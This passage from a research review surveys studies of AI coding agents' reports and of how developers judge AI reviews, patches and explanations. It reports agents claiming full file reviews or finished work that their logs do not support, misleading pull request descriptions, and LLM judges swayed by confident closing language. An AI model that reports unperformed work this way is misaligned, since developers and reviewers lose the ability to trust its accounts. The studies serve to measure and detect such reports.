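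The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. An agent that skips files will miss more defects whether or not it says so, so the false claim doesn't explain the difference. But the claim leaves the developer with no reason to check the files the agent skipped.

### What a challenged claim costs

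After a user challenged a claim, resolving the issue usually took several more exchanges. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases, two of which lacked a usable count of user turns.

| Measure | Average | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further user turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Recorded agent time | 12.71 minutes | 5.57 minutes | 32.31 minutes |

The averages are well above the medians because a few cases took much longer than the rest. After the misdirected push, the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's first attempt to fix this also went to the wrong place. It eventually found that the pull request came from a contributor's separate copy of the project, pushed the changes there and confirmed that the pull request included them.

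These times are much shorter than the hours that curl's developers spent on a bogus security report, but they cover only the periods when the agent was responding or running tools, not the time the user spent reading, testing and working out what had gone wrong. They also include some work that would have been necessary even if the agent's report had been honest, since the agent would still have had to push the changes to the right place.

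Users also expressed dissatisfaction more often in the disputed cases, in 342 of 849 messages (40.28%), compared with 152 of 849 messages (17.90%) from other SWE-chat sessions. A model labeled the emotion in each message, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

This comparison doesn't show that the false reports caused the dissatisfaction. The researchers chose the disputed cases because a user had objected, so some extra dissatisfaction was inevitable. The figure was still 30.71% excluding those first objections, but in many of these conversations the software was also still broken, which would annoy a user even if the agent had described it accurately. The comparison messages came from random points in other sessions, and the researchers did not match them by task or by whether the program worked.

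The cases are unrepresentative in other ways. They include only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. SWE-chat covers only public projects whose developers chose to record their sessions, and about 69% of its data comes from one agent, Claude Code. Sessions that developers abandoned without committing anything may have left no log. The 37.24% figure doesn't depend on a user's objection, but it comes from the same group of developers and may not apply to private company code.

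### Checking a report against the log

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to detect unsupported claims automatically. It receives the agent's report and the log up to that point, but none of the user's later objections. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the log and gives a verdict with supporting evidence. Its instructions draw on the four categories, so it checks, for example, whether a test result applies to the version the agent delivered.

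For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The published scores imply the following counts for the 484 unsupported and 1,872 supported claims.

| Method | Claims flagged | Flagged correctly | Unsupported claims missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 463 | 421 | 63 | 90.93% | 86.98% |
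| Plain request | 367 | 289 | 195 | 78.75% | 59.71% |

FaithDetector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the plain request. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code required the user to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this, but the plain request did not.

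FaithDetector was sometimes too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file, as the command normally does. The log showed that the file was absent before the command ran and that the command succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterward.

The plain request may have done worse partly because it didn't tell the model to examine every claim. If the model named only the most serious problems, Yang and colleagues counted every claim it hadn't mentioned as accepted. They acknowledge that the test can't show how much of the difference came from their categories. They also wrote the definition of an unsupported claim and labeled the test data, so a detector built on their definition had some advantage.

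A model can read an agent's log and still be an unreliable checker of the agent's work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell when an agent had wrongly claimed success. On a set of customer-service tasks, no judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to rely on confident closing language instead of confirming that the agent had made the required changes.

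### Pull request descriptions that don't match the code

A reviewer often has no log and sees only the proposed code and its description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined how well the two matched in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

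"Scope" measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. "File types" measures whether the change touches the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. "Task type" measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. If a description mentioned only tests and the change contained none, its similarity would be 0.6 even with scores of 1 on scope and task type. The researchers treated anything below 0.61 as a serious mismatch.

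They found 406 serious mismatches, or 1.7% of the total. This is much lower than the 37.24% in SWE-chat, but the two figures measure different things. The score doesn't show whether a patch fixes a crash or whether the agent ran the tests it mentions. It also missed many of the mismatches it was designed to find. Its precision and recall on 600 hand-labeled pull requests imply that it caught 23 of 42 misleading descriptions and wrongly flagged eight others.

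Two researchers then classified 432 pull requests with partial or serious mismatches. In 45.4% the description claimed changes that the code did not contain, in 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was unfinished or boilerplate text.

Developers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. The accepted pull requests with serious mismatches took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. After adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, Gong and colleagues still found statistically significant differences. They suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust.

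GitHub Copilot accounts for much of the gap in acceptance. It opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those 234. With Copilot excluded, the published figures imply acceptance rates of about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 83% for the rest, which shrinks the gap from 52 percentage points to about 20.

Some of Copilot's mismatches may have been unfinished drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent opens a pull request describing its plan but never adds the code, the developer has nothing to accept, and a more accurate description would not have prevented the rejection.

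Time to merge is also weak evidence of extra work. It covers only the 115 mismatched pull requests that developers accepted, and a pull request can wait for days without anyone reading it. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request, but the mismatched pull requests received fewer reviews and comments on average than the others.

### Who does the checking

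The person who submits an agent's change and description may not have checked either one. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how this affected them as reviewers. The study appears to use the same survey as *Plausible Is Not Enough*, so the two are not independent evidence.

Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-authored ones became common in their projects. One wrote that it feels unfair if AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues call the missing explanations, tests and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply what the submitter left out.

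Among these reviewers, 64.9% said a vague or generic AI-generated description would make them postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request. This was the most common reason, followed by very large changes and missing tests, at 51.0% each. Of the 200 usable answers about how their habits had changed, 62.5% mentioned more active checking, such as running the code themselves or reading generated tests closely.

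The difference between human and AI authors also remained when a change had passed automated tests. The survey asked how likely respondents were to accept such a change without asking for further explanation.

| Type of change | Likely to accept, human-authored | Likely to accept, AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
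| Reorganizing code without changing its behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap was widest for reorganized code, where the reviewer has to rely on a claim that nothing else has changed. Tests can miss a change in behavior, and Yang and colleagues often found this kind of claim to be wrong. The table probably overstates the effect of AI authorship, because the AI question always came second and mentioned human explanation. It also reports stated intentions rather than observed reviews.

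Many respondents wanted submitters to do more of the checking. Of the 171 usable suggestions for new team rules, a third were to require evidence suited to the change. One respondent wanted anyone submitting a database change to show how the database would carry out the new query, how large the test table was and how to undo the change if it failed.

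## Developers working with and without AI reviews and patches

Survey answers show how reviewers think they would treat AI-written work, while controlled experiments compare what developers do with and without an AI review or coding assistant. The AI's help points to particular lines, claims that something is wrong with them, gives reasons and often proposes a fix. An experiment that provides or withholds all of these together can measure whether the help works, but not how much of the effect comes from the reasons. To isolate that effect, researchers have to vary the explanation itself, as *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* did by changing how much of it people saw.

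### A review experiment with planted defects

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed six programs in which the researchers had planted defects. All the developers had worked professionally, and they averaged 11.4 years of programming experience. The programs, which included a maze generator and a to-do list, each had a Java and a Python version and ranged from 75 to 528 lines.

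The researchers planted 48 defects, modeled on the problems that reviewers usually report. Most, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program, made the code harder to maintain. The rest made it behave wrongly. For example, one program's option for converting numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8, so 255 would come out as 377 instead of FF. None of the defects crashed a program, since a developer would normally notice a crash before asking for a review.

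The researchers assigned each developer three programs, one under each condition:

- In the manual condition, the developer wrote the review from scratch.
- In the ChatGPT condition, the developer started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add others.
- In the ideal condition, the developer started from a review that listed every planted defect. The researchers had written it, but they had ChatGPT reword it and told participants that a tool had generated it.

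Some developers didn't finish all three, so the researchers analyzed a balanced set of 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

| Average per review, unless marked | Manual | ChatGPT's review | Ideal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
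| Total time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Developer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With ChatGPT's help, developers reported more issues but no more of the planted defects. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 (the author does not have to fix it before approval) to 3 (the author must). The planted defects averaged 2.2, the other issues that manual reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that starting from ChatGPT's review increases the number of minor issues found but not the number of serious ones. One of ChatGPT's minor comments called a method's logic sound and suggested adding comments to explain it, but ChatGPT had missed the hexadecimal bug.

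In the published regression, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted defect is almost exactly zero. But the estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about half the odds to about double. The severity ratings are also rough, because the two raters agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.315).

The differences in time were not statistically significant either. Manual reviews were the quickest on average, so there is no evidence here that AI reviews save time, but the experiment doesn't establish that they add time. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers spent any time they saved on checking the comments. With the ideal review, developers spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they wrote everything themselves. Yang and colleagues, in their benchmark of review agents,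 cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which those with automated reviews took longer on average to close.

Developers given the ideal review reported nearly all the planted defects and the others only half, but their confidence didn't differ significantly. Tufano and colleagues think this is because a list of problems doesn't help a reviewer understand the program.

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. The totals in the table give 81%, so the published figure is probably the average of the percentages for each review. Developers in real projects rejected most of the CodeRabbit comments they answered, but they would have had to make the changes, unlike the participants in this experiment. Tufano and colleagues don't report how many of ChatGPT's comments were false, so their results can't show how well the developers recognized invented problems.

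### Anchoring on the AI's comments

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point when making a judgment. A reviewer who starts from a list of comments may check those comments and then stop looking. ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted defects on average, and the final reviews that developers based on them covered a median of 50%. The developers therefore added few that ChatGPT had missed, although developers working alone found half of the planted defects.

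If the reviewers had kept the 42% of defects that ChatGPT found and then found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached 71%. This assumes that the defects ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find than the others. If people and ChatGPT mostly notice the same easy defects, a person would add little to ChatGPT's list even without anchoring.

The location of the comments is further evidence of anchoring. Developers working alone differed more in where they looked. Their reviews covered 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 for the reviews based on ChatGPT's, although individual reviews covered similar amounts of code. But some of this difference would arise without anchoring, because everyone who reviewed a program with ChatGPT's help received the same comments and usually kept them. Anchoring is a reasonable explanation of the results, but the experiment doesn't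 rule out this simpler one.

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli had 85 developers review code to test whether seeing other people's comments would bias them. About 70% of the participants were prone to availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. But according to Tufano and colleagues, the comments helped reviewers find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

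### Showing the AI review last

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI review only after they have finished their own. They think this could reveal more defects, though it would not save time. The proposal is sensible because reviewers would search the program before learning which parts the AI had commented on. Nobody in the experiment worked in that order, so the benefit is unknown. Reviewers might find 71% of the defects, as in the calculation above, or barely more than the 50% they find alone. Combining each manual review with ChatGPT's review of the same program would give a first estimate.

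Developers may not want to work this way. At WirelessCar, Aðalsteinsson and colleagues tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred getting the AI review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show whether they found more bugs that way.

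The best order also depends on how much the AI finds. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only afterward. In 2024, GPT-4 listed less than half of the planted defects. Anchoring does less harm when the AI's list is more complete, and with the ideal review it could make reviewers miss almost none of the planted defects. But Claude's list would still omit more than a third of the bugs found after merging, and a reviewer who looked only where Claude had looked would probably miss them too.

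Tufano and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small and ask for replications. A limited search found none from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling a revision as written by a person or by AI had no statistically supported effect, so people may defer to a ready-made suggestion regardless of its source. Every participant judged a proposed revision, so the experiment can't show how they would have reviewed the code without one.

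### OpenAI's critic study

An earlier study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), examined reviewers who had help from a model that found more bugs than they did. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters miss errors, so it trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in ChatGPT's Python code. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this check with a similarly named folder, which a developer can confirm by trying a path such as "/safedir2".

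To train and test CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code without knowing what the bugs were. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' shorter reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. For ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred a model-written critique to a human-written one in 63% of cases.

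The models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues describe its rate as "still quite high". Critiques with more comments caught more real bugs but also contained more false and trivial claims. To control this tradeoff, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest score:

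score = predicted quality rating + length bonus × number of comments

Raising the length bonus favors longer critiques, which find more bugs but also contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting was best for training ChatGPT.

In another part of the study, contractors wrote their reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments. They often kept or deleted a comment, but less often edited one or added their own. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. The contractors' critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided people, so the contractors removed only some of the bad comments.

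In both this study and the one by Tufano and colleagues, people working with a model found about as much as the better of the two would have found alone. The contractors helped by removing bad comments, which required checking claims already in front of them, whereas adding a missed bug would have required searching the rest of the code. They rarely added missed bugs to the reviews, which is consistent with anchoring, though CriticGPT may also have left them little to find.

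A critic's success can be hard to measure. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened in only 6% of cases. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the lower ratings were right, since a convincing critique of a nonexistent problem could also have lowered a rating.

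These results come from 2024 models and short pieces of code, usually without the rest of the project. The inserted bugs also differed from natural ones, because contractors chose bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed.

### A pilot study of vulnerability patching

Developers also use models to fix vulnerabilities. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan for an experiment on this and the results of a pilot with eight PhD students. The experiment has a crossover design, so each student in the pilot tried to repair four vulnerable Python programs, two with GPT-4o-mini and two without it. Half of the students had the assistant for the programs that the other half worked on alone. The students had to find each vulnerability themselves and had 20 minutes per program.

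The researchers looked for fake fixes, patches that keep a program working but leave it vulnerable. Students could run one set of tests while they worked. After they submitted a patch, the researchers ran hidden "ghost tests" that attacked the program in other ways. A patch counted as a fake fix if it passed all the functional tests but failed at least one security test, visible or hidden. Under this definition, submitting a working but vulnerable program unchanged would also count as a fake fix.

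| Result | Without the assistant | With GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 9 of 16 (56%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Passed all security tests | 7 of 16 (44%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Passed both | 7 of 16 (44%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Fake fixes | 2 of 16 (12%) | 0 of 16 |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 (31%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Biolo and colleagues predicted more fake fixes with the assistant, but the only two occurred without it. This difference was not statistically significant. If the assistant had no effect, both would fall in the unassisted group about 24% of the time. The pass rates differ by only one submission in each row. The average time was shorter with the assistant, but more of the assisted sessions ran out of time, so the pilot is weak evidence that the assistant speeds up repairs.

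The main study will recruit 60 freelance developers, give them 30 minutes per program and let them choose from three models. A limited search found no results from it. According to Biolo and colleagues' summary, earlier experiments on writing new code gave mixed results. Perry and colleagues (2023) found that people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found only marginal differences, and Asare and colleagues (2024) found that GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems.

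The paper reports the students' opinions of the assistant's help as comments and gives no average rating. Several had found it hard to write a patch on their own, so the assistant seemed necessary. They said they knew little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved, so they relied on the assistant and trusted its output without checking it much. Some also noticed that changing a single line could make the visible tests pass, which left them unsure whether their patches were correct.

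## How the quality of an explanation changes what people accept

To isolate the effect of a model's reasons, researchers give people the same patch, warning or answer with different explanations, or with none.

### Patches with and without an explanation

*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* reports an early test of this kind from 2023, using the repair tool AutoSD. In AutoSD, a model proposes a cause for the bug and writes an experiment to test it. A debugger runs the experiment, and the model decides whether the result supports the proposed cause. After up to three rounds, the model writes a patch, and the record of the rounds serves as the explanation. One patch looked arbitrary because it only converted some text to lower case, but the explanation showed that the capital letter in the program's "Chunked" header had caused the bug.

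Fourteen students and six professional developers each judged six patches from a pool of 12. They always saw the buggy code, the failing test and the patch, but they saw the explanation only half the time. All 12 patches made the failing test pass, but four were wrong.

Participants took about as long with an explanation as without one. They were more accurate with an explanation on seven of the 12 bugs, less accurate on two and equally accurate on three. Five of the seven bugs where accuracy improved were among the six from real projects, and they included both real-project bugs with wrong patches. But each bug received only about ten judgments, roughly five of them with the explanation. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would still occur by chance about 18% of the time.

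On one of the two bugs where accuracy fell, participants became more cautious and wanted more information. On the other, those who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. The researchers chose the bugs at random rather than for misleading explanations, so this single case is weak evidence of how often people would accept a bad explanation.

Students liked the explanations more than professionals did. More than half of the students were satisfied with AutoSD, compared with one of the six professionals. Students commonly thought a patch through first and then compared their reasoning with the tool's, which should limit anchoring. Half of the professionals considered explanations important in a repair tool, but the professionals objected that AutoSD's were wordy and did not connect the bug to what the software was supposed to do for its users. Without that connection,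 they said, they would have to verify an explanation rigorously and would gain little from it afterward.

More than 90% of the students said that real execution results increased their trust. In a separate test without human participants, the researchers let the model invent the results of its experiments instead of running them, and the share of runs that produced a patch passing all the tests fell from 73% to 63%. The model's statement that it had finished debugging was a sign of a better patch when the results were real, but of a worse one when they were invented. Nobody tested whether developers could tell real records from invented ones.

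### Explained security warnings

The first prototype in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sent a static analyzer's warning and the affected code to GPT-4 and displayed the model's explanation next to the warning. Twenty students and professionals each looked at screenshots of five warnings from the prototype and five from Qodana, a commercial analyzer, and judged whether the reported vulnerabilities were real.

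| Group | Judged correctly with GPT-4's explanations | Judged correctly with Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who used the prototype first | 52% | 56% |
| Ten people who used Qodana first | 30% | 24% |

Neither difference between the tools was statistically significant, and the overall averages were almost identical (41% and 40%). Johnson and colleagues attribute the much larger gap between the groups to the order of the tools, though with ten people in each, one group may have been better at the task. The study also found no evidence of faster decisions, since participants spent much of their time reading long explanations.

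Participants still rated the prototype's explanations higher than Qodana's, at an average of 4.24 out of 6 compared with 3.45, and 13 of the 20 chose the prototype over Qodana. However, the prototype's fixed format required a description of the vulnerability, and the model sometimes supplied one for a false alarm, an error that matters for triage.

Johnson and colleagues then built a version in which the model must look up the analyzer's rule and read the relevant code before it explains a warning. They compared it with an older version that sent a single request to a model. This time, 24 people worked in a real code editor on a Java application with known vulnerabilities.

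| Measure | Older version | Redesigned version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings judged correctly | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Time per warning | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 0.21 |
| Proposed fixes rated correct | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |

The redesign may have helped people choose a fix, but the evidence is borderline. There is little evidence about triage, because participants had 15 minutes for five warnings and decided on only 124 of 240. The two versions differed in layout as well as content, so any benefit may not come from the content alone. Both versions explained the warnings, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than no explanation.

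Ratings of trust in the tool's assessment rose by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, participants said that links from the explanation to the code helped them find and understand the problem. Some also found the links reassuring, but participants generally based their trust on their own reading of the code.

### Programmers given inaccurate comments

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave programmers inaccurate explanations. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. Each assertion described what a short function should return, and half were wrong.

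One function returns the values that two lists share, in order and without repeats. A language model wrote this incorrect assertion for it:

```python
# l1 and l2 are the two lists; ret is the function's result
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, so it compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error.

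The correct assertion for this function checks that every returned value is in both lists and that the result is sorted without repeats. Participants saw an assertion either with no comment or with one of four kinds:

| Kind of comment | Its description of the correct assertion |
|---|---|
| Exact | Every returned value is in both lists, and the result is sorted without repeats |
| Too strict | The same, but each value must also appear exactly once in each list |
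| Too loose | The same, but with no mention of repeats |
| Incorrect | The result contains all the values that the lists share |

The last comment is true of the function but not of the assertion, which would also accept an empty result. A programmer who believed that comment would think the assertion tested more than it does. One who believed the "too strict" comment might reject a correct assertion, because the function also handles lists where a value appears twice.

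Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, and poor comments reduced the odds of an accurate judgment by 42% compared with exact ones. For example, if participants were right 65% of the time with exact comments, they would be right about 52% of the time with poor ones.

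Poor comments also raised average confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. The reported results show that poor comments led to worse judgments than good comments, but not that they led to worse judgments than no comment.

Ten developers also thought aloud while judging assertions. They often compared each part of an assertion with the function's documentation. A developer could easily miss the error above this way, because the assertion does sort the values, check both lists and mention a count of one.

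The comments in Kaufman and colleagues' study restated what a line of code does. A limited search found no experiment that gave developers a deliberately false cause for a bug or vulnerability and then measured what they accepted. Most of the evidence on flawed reasons therefore comes from other fields.

### False trust in answers to exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check an answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed them DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each accurate judgment. The researchers measured false trust:

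false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Suppose a participant accepts five of the eight answers, including two of the four wrong ones. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the participant accepted, which is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Someone who accepted all eight answers would have a false trust of 50%.

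About 25 people saw each kind of explanation. The reasoning trace is the model's full chain of thought. A second model wrote the summaries, and a third wrote the arguments after seeing the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
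| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures show that false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. This contradicts their claim that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Full traces and one-sided arguments mainly led people to accept more right answers. One-sided arguments also raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

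The paper also claims that only explanations arguing both for and against an answer increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. However, summaries did both too, by smaller margins. Two-sided explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but even the 11-point gap between them and the one-sided argument could be due to chance, since each group judged only about 100 wrong answers.

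Participants' feeling that they understood the model was a poor sign that its answer was right. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it afterward. They said this of the full trace in only 56.5% of cases, although it was the only text the answering model had produced while reaching its answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged answers less accurately when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

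### Flawed reasons and confident wording

In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked simple factual claims with an AI's help. The researchers planted an error in half of the rationales and varied how certain the AI sounded and when the rationale appeared. In the published example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast of the United States. The flawed rationale for this answer includes the false claim that Miami is in California, followed by the correct claim that it lies on the Atlantic.

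| Version of the rationale | Answers accepted | Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) | Trust in the information (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 5.77 | 4.09 |
| Flawed | 86% | 5.47 | 3.81 |
| Ends with a statement of certainty | 96% | 5.96 | 4.14 |
| No statement about certainty | 91% | 5.59 | 3.97 |
| Ends with a statement of doubt | 84% | 5.31 | 3.75 |
| Appears with the answer | 89% | 5.66 | 3.92 |
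| Appears after a short delay | 95% | 5.60 | 3.91 |
| Appears when the user asks for it | 88% | 5.59 | 4.03 |

Correctness and certainty both had statistically significant effects on acceptance, while timing did not. One sentence about certainty changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for an error in the reasoning. That sentence contained no evidence about the claim, so a tool that always sounded certain would gain acceptance without being more accurate.

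The effect of the flawed rationales is harder to interpret. If the AI's answers were right throughout, as in the Miami example, people who rejected an answer because of its bad rationale made a mistake. A code reviewer could make the same mistake by dismissing a real vulnerability because the model gave the wrong cause. Participants were particularly wary when the rationale and the answer didn't match, but that wariness would not help when a wrong rationale matches a wrong patch, as in the repair of Lang-12.

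*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) asked people directly whether they noticed errors. Each of 800 participants read one AI judgment about whether the behavior in an image and a short text was morally acceptable, along with its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

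| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed contradictions and fabrications far more often than missing steps, which leave no visible error in the text. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six models, found in roughly 56% to 68% of cases. In a code review, the equivalent might be a "safe" verdict that cites a length check on one path into a function but omits another path that skips the check.

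Participants who missed an error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, almost the same as the ratings from those who read intact reasoning. Those who noticed an error gave much lower ratings, 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but people who already disagreed with a verdict may also have looked harder for faults in the reasoning.

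When the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for wording such as "might" and "perhaps". Agreement and trust were about the same for all three. The error-reporting rates appear to include responses to intact reasoning, because they are too low to cover only the flawed versions. Confident wording may therefore have led participants to raise fewer false alarms as well as miss some real errors, although the researchers report that its effect was strongest for missing steps.

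### Explanations that make checking easier

In the experiments on exam problems and moral judgments, the explanations gave people few ways to check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. They say people weigh the effort of checking against the reward for being right, and many explanations save them little effort. An explanation of a reading-test answer, for instance, may be as hard to follow as the passage itself. Likewise, a page of prose about a ten-line function may be as hard to follow as the code.

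Five studies with 731 people tested this account using a simulated AI that recommended an exit from a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones. The last study estimated how much money an explanation was worth to participants, and found that it was worth more when it was easy to understand and when the maze was hard. People therefore seem to put effort into explanations when the benefit justifies it, and don't simply defer to any explanation they see.

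*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar benefit in data analysis. A chatbot made claims about data and supported them with citations that opened the relevant steps and results of its analysis. Participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with the underlying code or no explanation. They also rated correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. The researchers suggest that the steps and results were easier to follow than code. A rationale in a developer tool can likewise point to the right lines of code but leave the reader to do most of the interpretation.

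### Arguments against the AI's answer

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

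Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. The researchers therefore added a counter-explanation whenever a participant's trust score rose above 8, restating the AI's answer and giving one or two reasons to doubt it. When trust was high, these counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved final decisions by 8% to 20%.

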